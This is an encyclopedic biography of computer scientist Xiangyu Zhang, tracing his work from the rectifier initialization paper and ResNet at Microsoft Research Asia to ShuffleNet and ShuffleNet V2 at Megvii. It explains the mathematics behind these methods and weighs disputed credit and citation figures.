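# Xiangyu Zhang: career and research from ResNet to StepFun

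## Student years at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft Research Asia, to early 2015

Xiangyu Zhang (张祥雨) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief scientist of StepFun, a Chinese company that builds large language models. He is best known as one of ResNet's four authors. ResNet, a neural network design published in 2015, made very deep networks trainable, and most large networks now use its residual connections. The standard computer science bibliography, dblp, lists him as *Xiangyu Zhang 0005*, alongside eleven other researchers with the same name.

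### Convolutional networks and the ImageNet challenge

Zhang's early research was all about convolutional networks, which are neural networks that scan an image with layers of small learned filters. A filter is a grid of numbers called weights, often three by three. The network slides the grid across the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a "feature map", with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, so later layers can pick out larger and more complicated shapes. The network ends with a few "fully connected" layers, in which every unit takes in all the numbers from the previous layer. The last of these layers gives a score to each possible label.

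A training program sets the filters, so nobody writes them by hand. It starts with random weights, runs labelled pictures through the network, and works backwards from each error to calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then uses the gradient to adjust the weights a little at a time.

The field measured its progress on the ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a contest held annually since 2010, with entrants from more than fifty institutions. In the main task, a program trains on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then sorts new ones into 1,000 classes. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a photograph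 may show more than one object, such as a horse cart and a minibus.

Zhang was a student while the winning error in the classification contest was falling steeply. It was 28.2% in 2010, according to the yearly list in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). It fell to 16.4% in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won. The organisers retired the contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

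### From a modelling contest to deep learning

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering at Xi'an Jiaotong University between 2008 and 2012, then completed a doctorate there in control science and engineering in 2017. The university's *2 XJTU alumni awarded 2023 Future Science Prize* (2023) gives these dates and describes the doctorate as a collaboration with Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. In such joint programmes, students belong to the university but do their research in the company's laboratory. Zhang's papers from the period list his Xi'an Jiaotong affiliation and note that he did the work during an internship at Microsoft.

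Most of the personal detail about these years comes from one 2019 article, *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*, which Xi'an Jiaotong University reposted from the Chinese financial site Hexun. The article draws on an interview with Zhang, who was by then running a research group at a company where his old mentor was head of research. It is the only source for the modelling contest, the entrance test, the choice of thesis topic and the reproduction of AlexNet, so these stories are only as reliable as a friendly interview.

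In 2011, his third year as an undergraduate, Zhang was named a Finalist in the American Mathematical Contest in Modeling. This meant he had been nominated for the top prize, and it was the university's best result in the contest up to then. The result qualified him for an internship at Microsoft Research Asia, where three candidates were competing for one place. Jian Sun, a principal researcher at the laboratory, gave them a month to make face detection ten times faster. Zhang did it in about three days by tuning the existing model's parameters, without deep learning, and Sun took him on immediately.

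Sun had earned his own bachelor's degree and doctorate at Xi'an Jiaotong, and he led the laboratory's visual computing group. According to the profile, Sun and Kaiming He, another member of the group, were Zhang's teachers in the joint programme. Zhang specialised in programming there. He was the only member who knew CUDA, the system for writing programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, so he worked on several colleagues' projects, including a game called Head Dance and a tool for laying out pictures in a browser.

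When his thesis topic came up in 2013, Zhang was leaning towards faces, which the group already worked on. Sun expected deep learning to take off and told him to work on that instead, which made Zhang the first doctoral student in Sun's group to do so. His first task was to reproduce AlexNet, which took two months because he wrote all the underlying code himself.

There was little public software for training such networks, so Zhang wrote a general framework that ran on both CPUs and GPUs. When Caffe, a public library for the same purpose, appeared at the end of 2013, he changed his framework's interface to match it and called the result Caffe Pro. It could spread training over several GPUs, and the profile describes it as groundwork for ResNet.

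The group's papers partly support this. In June 2014 they described an implementation based on public code, including Caffe, that could train each network on a single graphics chip in two to four weeks. By February 2015 the group was using "our modification of the Caffe library", which split each batch of images across several chips and ran 3.8 times faster on four chips and 6.0 times faster on eight. The name Caffe Pro and the claim that Zhang wrote it come from the profile, not the papers.

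### The first joint papers

Sun then teamed Zhang with He, who had been working on image reconstruction and hashing, and Shaoqing Ren, a fellow intern from the University of Science and Technology of China who had been working on faces. The four later wrote the ResNet paper.

Their first result let networks accept images of any size. Networks of the time accepted only one size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so users had to crop or stretch everything else. In *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2014) traced the restriction to the fully connected layers, which need an input of fixed length, whereas filters can slide over a picture of any size. They added a layer between the filters and the fully connected layers that divides each feature map into a fixed number of cells, whatever its dimensions, and keeps only the largest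 value in each cell. Grids of 3×3, 2×2 and 1×1 have 14 cells in total, so 256 filters always give 3,584 numbers. In Microsoft Research's *A New, Deep-Learning Take on Image Recognition* (2014), He compared this to covering canvases of different sizes with the same number of sheets of paper by adjusting the size of the sheets.

The largest gain was in object detection, which involves both locating and identifying objects. R-CNN, the leading method, ran its network separately on thousands of regions of each image. With the new layer, the network could run once over the whole image and pool each region's features from the shared maps. This made feature computation 24 to 102 times faster at similar or better accuracy.

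Zhang was first author of the other early paper, *Efficient and Accurate Approximations of Nonlinear Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2014), which also concerned speed. He and his co-authors observed that the filters in a layer overlap heavily in what they detect. In one layer with 256 filters, 128 combinations of their outputs carried more than 99.9% of the variation. One can therefore replace the layer with two that together need less computation: a smaller set of filters, and a step that rebuilds the full set of outputs from theirs. Earlier methods chose the replacement to match each layer's raw sums. Zhang and his co-authors instead matched the values after the network's next operation, which sets negative sums to zero, so the approximation didn't need to reproduce the exact values of those sums. They also fitted each layer to the slightly inaccurate input it would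 receive from the approximated layers before it, which kept errors from accumulating.

The resulting network ran four times faster, with top-5 error 0.9 percentage points higher. An extended version from May 2015, *Accelerating Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Classification and Detection* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2015), achieved the same speedup on the much deeper VGG-16 network with an error increase of 0.3 points.

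### The rectifier paper of February 2015

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: f(y) = max(0, y). A network needs a nonlinear function like this between its layers, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Almost everyone used ReLU by 2015, but the rules for setting up a network still came from a theory that didn't account for it. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) changed both the unit itself and the starting weights.

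The new unit, the parametric ReLU or PReLU, keeps a fraction of the negative side:

f(y) = y when y > 0, and f(y) = a·y when y ≤ 0.

The network learns the slope a along with its weights. With a = 0 the unit is an ordinary ReLU. Others had already tried a small fixed slope of 0.01, which made almost no difference to accuracy. By learning the slope, PReLU cut the top-5 error of a 14-layer test network from 13.34% to 12.75%. A version with one shared slope per layer, which added only 13 parameters to the whole network, did nearly as well at 12.87%. The learned slopes were largest in the first layer, at about 0.6, and generally smaller in later layers. He and his co-authors read this as the network keeping more information early on and discarding more of it later, closer to the final classification.

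The second change has lasted longer. It concerns initialization, the rule for setting a network's random starting weights. As the signal passes from layer to layer, it fades if the weights are too small and explodes if they are too large. In either case the gradients become useless and training fails. A short calculation gives the right size for the weights.

Take one unit. It adds up n products, each a weight w times an input x. If the weights and inputs are independent and the weights average zero, the variance of the sum y is

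Var[y] = n · Var[w] · E[x²],

where E[x²] is the average squared input. That input is what ReLU let through from the previous layer. Before ReLU the previous layer's sums were spread evenly around zero, so half of them were negative, and ReLU set that half to zero. The average square therefore drops by half:

E[x²] = ½ · Var[y of the previous layer].

Put the two lines together, and each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ · n · Var[w]. To keep the signal at a constant strength this factor must equal 1, which gives

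Var[w] = 2/n.

Applying the same argument to the gradients in the backward pass gives the same formula, but with n counted over a layer's outputs instead of its inputs. Either version is enough in practice.

The older rule, known as "Xavier" initialization after Xavier Glorot, who published it with Yoshua Bengio in 2010, treated the units as linear. A linear unit loses nothing, so the factor ½ disappears and the rule becomes Var[w] = 1/n. A test by He and his colleagues showed why the missing factor of two matters, at least in a deep enough network. They added sixteen layers, each with 256 filters of size 2×2, to their 14-layer network, for a total of 30. A unit in those layers has 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 inputs, so the older rule draws its weights with a standard deviation of √(1/1,024), or about 0.031, and the new rule with √(2/1,024), or about 0.044.

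The new rule keeps the signal's strength constant from layer to layer. Under the older rule, each layer shrinks the signal by a factor of √2, leaving roughly 1/33,000 of it after 30 layers. In the experiment, the 30-layer network trained under the new rule but stalled completely under the older one, with vanishing gradients, however long it ran. A 22-layer network trained under both rules, though it started learning sooner under the new one. Over 22 layers, the older rule still leaves about 1/2,000 of the signal, which is apparently enough for training.

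Even with the new rule, the 30-layer network was less accurate than the 14-layer one it was built from, with a top-5 error of 16.59% against 13.34%. On the 14-layer network, the new rule barely improved on the older one, which gave an error of 13.44%. Zhang and his coauthors admitted that they had seen no benefit from extreme depth and could only guess at the reason. Ten months later, they addressed the problem with ResNet.

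The rule is usually called "He" or "Kaiming" initialization, after the paper's first author, but the profile credits Zhang with deriving it. In that account, Zhang realised one day that deep networks were failing because of vanishing gradients, saw that a few independence assumptions would yield a rule for the weights, and worked out the formulas. The profile also says that people inside Microsoft then called it the "xiangyu" initialization, though no second source confirms the nickname. The usual name reflects only the order of authors, and the paper doesn't state who did what. Zhang's claim is plausible, since he wrote the training code and would have watched the networks stall, but it comes from an interview with him.

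### The record and the human figure

The main result was a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set, below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had reported for a human. It was the first published result below that figure, although *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which came later the same year, with being first. The group submitted its predictions to the organisers' server between the 2014 and 2015 contests, so the result was not a contest entry. Its 2014 entry had an error of 8.06%.

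The results of the individual networks behind the record show where the improvement came from. The first four figures below are for the validation set and the last is for the test set.

| Network | Change from the row above | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| A, 19 layers, ReLU | | 6.51% |
| A, 19 layers, PReLU | learned slopes | 6.28% |
| B, 22 layers, PReLU | three more layers | 6.27% |
| C, 22 layers, PReLU | more filters in each layer | 5.71% |
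| Six networks combined | averaging over models | 4.94% |

PReLU accounted for about a quarter of a point of the drop, and extra depth for almost none. The other 1.3 points or so came from making the network wider and then combining several networks. Network C needed 2.3 times as much computation as B and took three to four weeks to train on eight graphics chips. The initialization rule helped lower the starting error by letting the group train its large networks from scratch instead of growing them from smaller ones. Kaiming He and his co-authors thought this was the main reason network A already beat the best earlier single network, which had an error of 7.1%.

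The human error rate of 5.1% is less certain than it looks. It came from one person, who had practised on the validation images and worked with a screen that showed 13 sample pictures for each class. That person labelled 1,500 test images, so 5.1% is about 77 mistakes. Chance alone could easily move the figure by half a percentage point, which is more than the gap of 0.16 points between 4.94% and 5.1%. Many of the mistakes also had little to do with eyesight, such as not knowing a dog's breed or forgetting that a class was on the list.

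VentureBeat ran the headline *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google*, but the researchers were more careful. They wrote that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still failed on objects any person would recognise. Sun made the same point in Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, a company post of 10 February 2015. Sun said that people never confuse a sheep with a cow and computers sometimes do, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

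Zhang was harsher when he looked back in 2019. He told his interviewer that he had been very dissatisfied with the result and that beating humans was mostly a gimmick (噱头). The methods did not work especially well, he said, and the score came mainly from tuning and combining many models. The table supports this for the wider and combined networks, but he was too hard on the initialization rule, which is still in everyday use. The group had widened its networks because adding depth had stopped helping. When they added between three and nine layers to network B, error was higher on both the training images and new ones, at least over the first 20 passes through the data, after which they ran out of time.

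## ResNet, 2015 to 2016, and the recognition that followed

### Deeper networks with higher training error

The deepened network B had a higher training error, which rules out overfitting. An overfitted network has memorised its training images, so it does well on them but badly on anything else. When a network does badly even on its training images, training has failed to find good weights.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) called this problem "degradation" and reproduced it with "plain" networks, which simply stack one layer on another. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training.

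This is odd, because a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one must exist. If 16 layers that copy their input to their output were added to the trained 18-layer network, the resulting 34-layer network would give the same answers. Yet training doesn't find a 34-layer network that good.

Vanishing gradients were probably not the cause either. The four authors used their initialization rule and batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, and the gradients they measured stayed at a healthy size. Training three times as long didn't remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason to later research.

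### The residual block

ResNet changes what the layers have to learn. Suppose the best thing a pair of layers could do with its input x is to compute some function H(x). In a plain network the two layers must learn H(x) itself. In ResNet they learn only the difference between H(x) and the input, F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut around them adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x.

The two layers and their shortcut form a residual block. For the block to copy its input, training only has to push the weights towards zero, so that F(x) disappears and x remains. Without the shortcut, training would have to find weights that reproduce x exactly after a ReLU has altered it.

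The best function for a block is rarely an exact copy of its input, but Zhang and his co-authors expected it to be closer to a copy than to zero. Each block would then have only a small correction to learn. Consistent with this, they found that layers in residual networks generally produced weaker outputs than layers in plain ones, and that the outputs were weaker still in deeper residual networks.

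The shortcut has no weights and requires only one extra addition, so a plain and a residual network can match in size and computation. But in the few places where the number of filters doubles, x no longer fits F(x), so the researchers either padded x with zeros or resized it with a small learned filter, with little difference in the results.

The sum also helps the gradient on its way back. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked this out for a chain of blocks with nothing but additions on the shortcut path. Let x₁ be the input to an early block, xₙ the input to a later one, and Fᵢ the correction that block i adds. Then

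xₙ = x₁ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ₋₁.

If E is the network's error, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂x₁ = ∂E/∂xₙ · (1 + ∂(F₁ + … + Fₙ₋₁)/∂x₁).

Because of the 1, the gradient at the later block reaches the earlier one in full, whatever the layers between them add to it. In a plain network, the gradient is a product with a factor for every layer, so many small factors can shrink it to almost nothing. The equation explains why signals travel easily through a very deep ResNet, but it doesn't explain why the plain 34-layer network trained badly, since its gradients were healthy, not vanishing.

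### Results in 2015

The main experiment compared plain networks with residual networks that differed only in having shortcuts. The figures are top-1 error, the share of ImageNet validation images for which the network's best guess is wrong.

| Depth | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts sped up early training of the 18-layer network but hardly changed its final accuracy. They cut the 34-layer network's error by 3.5 percentage points, and that network now beat the 18-layer one on the training images as well.

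To keep computation manageable in deeper networks, Zhang and his co-authors switched to a three-layer "bottleneck" block. Its first layer reduces 256 feature maps to 64, the second applies 3×3 filters to those, and the third restores the original 256. Their 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014. Top-5 validation error fell from 5.71% at 34 layers to 5.25% at 50, 4.60% at 101 and 4.49% at 152, so the last 51 layers reduced it by only 0.11 percentage points.

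The contest entry combined six networks of different depths, only two of them with 152 layers, and had a top-5 error of 3.57% on the test set. Combining models helped, as it had in February, but the best single network already had a lower error than any earlier combination. The team also came first in ImageNet detection and localization, and in detection and segmentation (outlining each object) at COCO, a contest that Microsoft had originally funded. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Deep Residual Learning*, their slides on the contests, that they beat second place in those four tasks by 11% to 27% in relative terms.

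Contest entries include many other refinements, so a smaller test in the paper is better evidence that the network itself improved the results. Zhang and his co-authors replaced the VGG-16 network in Faster R-CNN, an existing object detector, with a 101-layer ResNet and left the rest of the method unchanged. The detector's score on COCO's standard measure rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

They also trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its training error was below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, against 6.43% for a 110-layer network. They attributed the higher test error to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 small images to learn from.

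### The 2016 follow-up: keeping the shortcut clear

In the follow-up paper, the authors tested whether the shortcut needs to be an exact copy. They altered every shortcut in the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has 54 blocks. Some versions used a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

| Shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 6.61% |
| Gate on the shortcut only, starting almost fully open | 6.91% |
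| Gates on both the shortcut and the layers, best setting | 8.70% |
| Learned 1×1 filters | 12.22% |
| Shortcut and layers both halved | 12.35% |
| Shortcut halved, layers unchanged | Above 20%, counted as a failure |

Halving the shortcut does so much damage because the effect compounds. After 54 blocks, the directly copied part of the signal has shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor on the way back. The versions with 1×1 filters or with a gate on the shortcut alone had more weights than the original and could in principle have learned to copy exactly, yet their training error was higher. As with plain networks, training failed to find a good solution that was available.

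The original ResNet's main path wasn't completely clear, because a ReLU after each addition set negative values to zero. Zhang and his colleagues moved the ReLU and batch normalization to the start of the block, ahead of the weights, so that only additions remained on the main path. They called this "pre-activation". In a 1,001-layer network, the change cut the CIFAR-10 error from 7.61% to 4.92%, and to 4.62% with smaller training batches.

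At ordinary depths the change mattered much less. On ImageNet it lowered the 152-layer network's top-1 error from 21.3% to 21.1%. The 200-layer network improved more, from 21.8% to 20.7%. The original 200-layer version had been worse than the 152-layer one despite a lower training error, so this time the authors blamed overfitting. They thought the new order helped because every layer of weights now received normalised input.

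### Who did what

The ResNet paper lists Kaiming He first, then Zhang, Ren and Sun, and has no statement of who contributed what. By the field's usual convention, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last was the senior researcher. When Microsoft announced the contest results, it described Sun as leading the project with the other three as teammates. The contest slides also list Jifeng Dai, who is not an author of the paper.

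Zhang gave his own account in the 2019 interview that Xi'an Jiaotong University reposted. After the February record, he went back to GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, because it was so accurate for so little computation. After studying it for several months, he decided that the essential part was a short path through each building block, a single 1×1 filter layer running beside longer routes. He guessed that GoogLeNet was accurate because it was deep, and that its 22 layers could be trained only because a short, direct path ran through them.

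Zhang then designed a network that repeatedly nested one building unit inside itself. However complicated the network became, it always kept one short path. He called it a "fractal" network (分形网) and took it to Kaiming He, who found it too complex and advised him to look for a simpler form. Zhang reasoned that the shortest path determines how easily a network trains and the longest path determines what it can do. The shortest path should therefore have no layers, which is ResNet's shortcut, while the longest could be as deep as they liked. Zhang said that Kaiming He's insistence on simplicity was the core of ResNet. According to the profile, Zhang was responsible for the code, both the underlying framework and the contest entries.

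The paper explains the same design differently, starting from degradation and the argument about copying layers. It mentions GoogLeNet only among earlier networks with shortcuts. This is compatible with Zhang's account, since papers seldom follow the order of discovery. The paper also describes GoogLeNet's building block as Zhang saw it, as a shortcut branch beside a few deeper ones, and Microsoft's announcement mentions months of trial and error.

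If Zhang's account is right, he contributed the reasoning about short paths as well as programming, and Kaiming He pushed him to reduce the idea to its simplest form. But the fractal network and the conversation about it are known only from Zhang's recollection almost four years later. Neither the paper nor Microsoft's announcement confirms them.

### The dispute over Highway Networks

ResNet was not the first very deep network with shortcuts. In May 2015, seven months before the ResNet paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, reported that they could directly train networks with hundreds of layers. A highway layer uses a gate g(x) to mix its own output with its input:

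y = g(x) · F(x) + (1 − g(x)) · x.

When the gate is near 0, the input passes through almost unchanged, and when the gate is near 1, the layer replaces the input. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber explained in *Training Very Deep Networks* (July 2015) that the idea came from long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997.

Schmidhuber has argued for years that ResNet's authors receive credit for his group's invention. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) traced the idea back to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, written under Schmidhuber, which proposed connections with a fixed weight of 1.0 to keep gradients from vanishing in networks that process sequences. akmaier (2026) largely agreed with him in *Five Months in Munich*, a commentary on a later Schmidhuber essay, calling ResNet a simplified special case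 of Highway Networks that made the idea popular in computer vision.

Zhang and his co-authors cited both highway papers in the ResNet paper as "concurrent" work, a description that favors ResNet, since the first had appeared seven months earlier. They pointed out that ResNet's shortcuts have no weights and never close, whereas highway gates have weights and can close, at which point the layer no longer learns a residual. They added that Highway Networks had not shown better accuracy at extreme depth, such as over 100 layers.

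Both differences are real. In the formula above, opening the shortcut fully means setting g(x) to 0, which also switches off F(x). No setting of this single gate gives F(x) + x, so ResNet is a special case only of a version with separate gates for the two paths. ResNet also had a lower error on CIFAR-10, at 6.43% with 110 layers and 1.7 million weights, compared with 7.54% for the best highway network, which had 2.3 million weights. In the 2016 tests, gates on both paths raised the error from 6.61% to 8.70%, although the ResNet team built and tuned that version.

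Schmidhuber's group was therefore first to train very deep feedforward networks with shortcuts, and the principle is older than that work. Zhang and his co-authors showed that the gates were unnecessary, and that without them extra depth made networks more accurate. This result persuaded other researchers to adopt the design. If Zhang's account of starting from GoogLeNet is correct, he also reached the shortcut by a different route, though Schmidhuber's group still published first.

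### Prizes

The ResNet paper won the best paper award at the 2016 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings.

The largest prize came on 16 August 2023, when the Future Science Prize committee named Kaiming He, Sun, Ren and Zhang the year's laureates in mathematics and computer science for residual learning, which it called a fundamental contribution to AI. Sun received the prize posthumously. A group of scientists and entrepreneurs founded the privately funded prize, which pays US$1 million in each category. Researchers of any nationality are eligible, but the work must have taken place mostly in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. ResNet qualified because the four had developed it at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

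The committee honoured them "as a team" and didn't divide the credit. It also listed AlphaGo, AlphaFold and ChatGPT among the breakthroughs that residual learning had made possible.

### Citation counts

A *Nature* article that Kaiming He cites on his home page, *Kaiming He 何恺明*, ranks ResNet first by citations among all papers published since 2000. Schmidhuber, despite his objections, gives it the same rank. The paper had just over 20,000 citations at the time of Zhang's 2019 interview. By July 2026 it had 224,036, according to the page *Kaiming He* in AnswerThis's commercial index of research papers.

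Totals for Zhang himself vary widely:

- AnswerThis' *Xiangyu Zhang* gave him 437 publications and 299,540 citations in June 2026.
- Rankless' *Xiangyu Zhang* gave him 146 papers and about 125,700 citations in October 2025.

The citation totals differ mainly because Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has been cited too. In June 2026, Rankless' *Kaiming He* listed 132,108 citations for ResNet alone. That is more than Rankless had counted for all of Zhang's work eight months earlier, so the two figures can't be used to calculate ResNet's share of his citations.

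The publication counts are less reliable, probably because the sites confuse Zhang with namesakes. AnswerThis gives his employer as Zero to Three, an American charity for infants and toddlers, and Rankless lists *Chemical Reviews* among the journals he has published in. Two other bibliographies, dblp and CSAuthors, separate him from his namesakes. In spring 2025, dblp listed 10 journal articles, 88 conference papers and 126 preprints, many of them the same work in two versions. The CSAuthors page *Xiangyu Zhang* listed at least 182 papers that September. AnswerThis's count of 437 is therefore far too high, and Rankless's count of 146 seems to omit some of his papers and include some by other people.

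However, other researchers named Xiangyu Zhang account for at most 8% of the AnswerThis citation total. The ten most-cited entries on its list are all this Zhang's work, and they have 276,912 citations, or 92% of the total.

ResNet, which Zhang wrote with three co-authors, accounts for most of the remaining citations. AnswerThis lists the conference paper with 210,890 citations and the preprint separately with 4,547. Together they have 215,437, or 72% of Zhang's total. The other papers in the top ten that he wrote with Kaiming He, Ren and Sun bring the share to 86%. The four later papers in the top ten, from his years at Megvii, have 19,268 citations, which would be a strong record for most researchers but is about 6% of his total.

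### Residual connections in language models

Most networks that now use residual connections do not process photographs. A language model built on the Transformer, the standard design since 2017, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. One kind of layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and another processes each token separately. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list, as in y = F(x) + x. In 2016, Zhang and his co-authors recommended normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after the addition, and most such models since GPT-2 in 2019 have done so.

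In 2024, a group at ByteDance tried to improve on the single shortcut with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel copies of the list and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. The mixing brings back the problem of the halved shortcuts, because the mixing matrices multiply together from layer to layer and can make the signal grow or fade uncontrollably.

At the end of December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a remedy called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. It requires every entry in each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers there are, and the total across the copies stays the same. In DeepSeek's test on a 27-billion-parameter model, training became unstable with unrestricted mixing but stayed stable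 with the restriction. With only one copy of the list, the matrix is a single number that must equal 1, which gives ResNet's original shortcut.

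## Research leadership at Megvii

Jian Sun left Microsoft in July 2016, seven months after the ResNet paper, to become chief scientist of Megvii and head of its research institute. Megvii, also known as Face++, is a Beijing company that sells face recognition and other computer vision systems. Asia Growth Partners' *MEGVII*, a supplier directory entry that repeats the company's own description, lists 2011 as its founding year and about 3,000 employees.

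Zhang followed Sun to Megvii, probably in late 2016 or the first half of 2017. According to the 2019 profile that Xi'an Jiaotong University reposted, he joined after his doctorate, which he completed in 2017. But the same profile also says he had just joined Megvii when he reviewed a paper on a network called Xception, which became public in October 2016. By July 2017, his papers listed him as a Megvii researcher. He may therefore have started before the university formally awarded his degree.

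By April 2019 Zhang headed Megvii's base-model group (基础模型组), and he still held the post in August 2023, when Xi'an Jiaotong University translated the group's name as "Basic Modules Group". In 2019 the term 基础模型 meant general-purpose image-recognition networks on which Megvii could build its products, though it now usually means "foundation model", the kind of large model behind chatbots.

The group had just over 30 people in 2019, and its job was to find models with both academic and commercial value. It designed fast networks, automated network design and made trained networks smaller. Zhang planned research directions with the group's employees and interns, though Sun had suggested the two main themes, fast networks in 2017 and automated design in 2018.

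### ShuffleNet

When Zhang arrived, Megvii was struggling to get its products onto phones because it had no dependable network small enough to run on them. Reviewing the Xception paper convinced him that its approach would suit phones. He began working on the problem with a colleague, Xinyu Zhou, and according to the profile, they both thought of the shuffle at the same time. They are joint first authors of the resulting paper, with Zhang listed first.

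The difficulty lay in the 1×1 convolutions, which combine the values of all the feature maps, or channels, at a single position. Xception had already reduced the computation in the 3×3 step with "depthwise" convolution, which gives each channel its own 3×3 filter instead of applying every filter to every channel. That left nearly all the computation in the 1×1 layers. This limited tiny networks to a few channels, which lowered their accuracy.

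Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *ShuffleNet*, divided the channels into groups and let each 1×1 filter read only its own group. Take a ResNet bottleneck block with c channels going in and out and m channels in the middle. For each position in the image it needs

2cm + 9m²

multiplications: cm to reduce the channels, 9m² for the 3×3 filters, and another cm to restore them. A ShuffleNet block with g groups needs

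2cm/g + 9m.

With c = 240, m = 60 and g = 3, the ResNet block needs 28,800 + 32,400 = 61,200 multiplications. The ShuffleNet block needs 9,600 + 540 = 10,140, about a sixth as many. With depthwise filters but no groups, it would need 29,340, with 98% of them in the 1×1 layers.

If several grouped layers follow one another, the groups never exchange information, and the network behaves like several narrow networks side by side. The channel shuffle fixes this by rearranging the channels between layers. Suppose three groups hold the channels A1 A2 A3, B1 B2 B3 and C1 C2 C3. After the shuffle, they hold A1 B1 C1, A2 B2 C2 and A3 B3 C3, so each group in the next layer receives a channel from every group in the previous layer. The shuffle needs no multiplications because it only moves numbers around. In a network with eight groups, it cut top-1 error on ImageNet from 37.6% to 32.4%.

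The researchers also put different blocks into the same overall network and adjusted the number of channels so that each version needed the same amount of computation.

| Multiplications and additions per image | ResNet block, top-1 error | ShuffleNet block, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| 38 million | 48.8% | 41.6% |
| 13 million | 63.7% | 52.7% |

ShuffleNet's advantage grew as networks got smaller, as one would expect if having too few channels limited small networks. At about 40 million operations, Google's MobileNet, a rival design for phones, had an error of 49.4%, nearly eight points higher than ShuffleNet's.

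A small ShuffleNet took 15.2 milliseconds per image on a phone processor, the Snapdragon 820, compared with 184 for AlexNet, which had about the same accuracy. ShuffleNet was 12 to 14 times faster, depending on image size. This was less than the theoretical speedup, since ShuffleNet needed only about a nineteenth of AlexNet's operations.

According to the profile, ShuffleNet powered face unlock on Android phones from vivo, Xiaomi and Smartisan after Apple introduced the feature on the iPhone X in 2017, and it helped Megvii win orders from OPPO and Xiaomi. The closest to a second source is the follow-up paper, in which Zhang and his co-authors wrote that ShuffleNet was widely used on low-end devices such as phones. They were describing their own work, and they didn't name any manufacturers or mention face unlock. The profile's account is plausible because Megvii sold face recognition to phone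 makers, but the details come only from the profile.

### ShuffleNet V2

The next paper, *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), addressed the gap between theoretical and actual speed. Zhang was second of four authors, and a note gave him and Ningning Ma equal credit. The four argued that designers were optimising the wrong number. Designers were counting multiplications, but a chip also spends time fetching data from memory, starting each operation and waiting for one operation to finish before the next can begin.

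A 1×1 layer illustrates the memory problem. With c₁ input channels, c₂ output channels and an image of h × w positions, the layer needs hw·c₁c₂ multiplications and reads or writes hw(c₁ + c₂) + c₁c₂ numbers. For a fixed image size and product c₁c₂, it reads or writes the fewest numbers when c₁ and c₂ are equal. On a 56×56 image, a layer with 128 input and 128 output channels reads or writes about 819,000 numbers. A layer with 36 input and 432 output channels needs slightly fewer multiplications but reads or writes 1.48 million numbers. In a test network built from such layers, the uneven version ran at about half the speed on a GPU.

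From this and three other experiments, each holding the number of multiplications roughly constant or removing operations that need almost none, they drew four design rules:

- Give each layer as many output channels as input channels.
- Use groups sparingly. Eight groups ran 1.9 to 3.9 times slower than one on the graphics chip, and 22% to 30% slower on a phone chip.
- Avoid splitting a block into many small operations. Four in a row ran up to three times slower than a single large one on the graphics chip, but only slightly slower on the phone chip.
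- Count the cheap steps too. Removing ReLU and the shortcut addition from a ResNet block sped it up by around 20%.

The original ShuffleNet broke the first two rules. In the new version, each block splits its channels in half. One half passes through unchanged, while the other goes through a 1×1 layer, a depthwise 3×3 layer and another 1×1 layer. All three layers have the same width, and the 1×1 layers don't use groups. The block then joins the halves and shuffles the channels. The unchanged half works much like ResNet's shortcut, but it isn't added to the other half's output.

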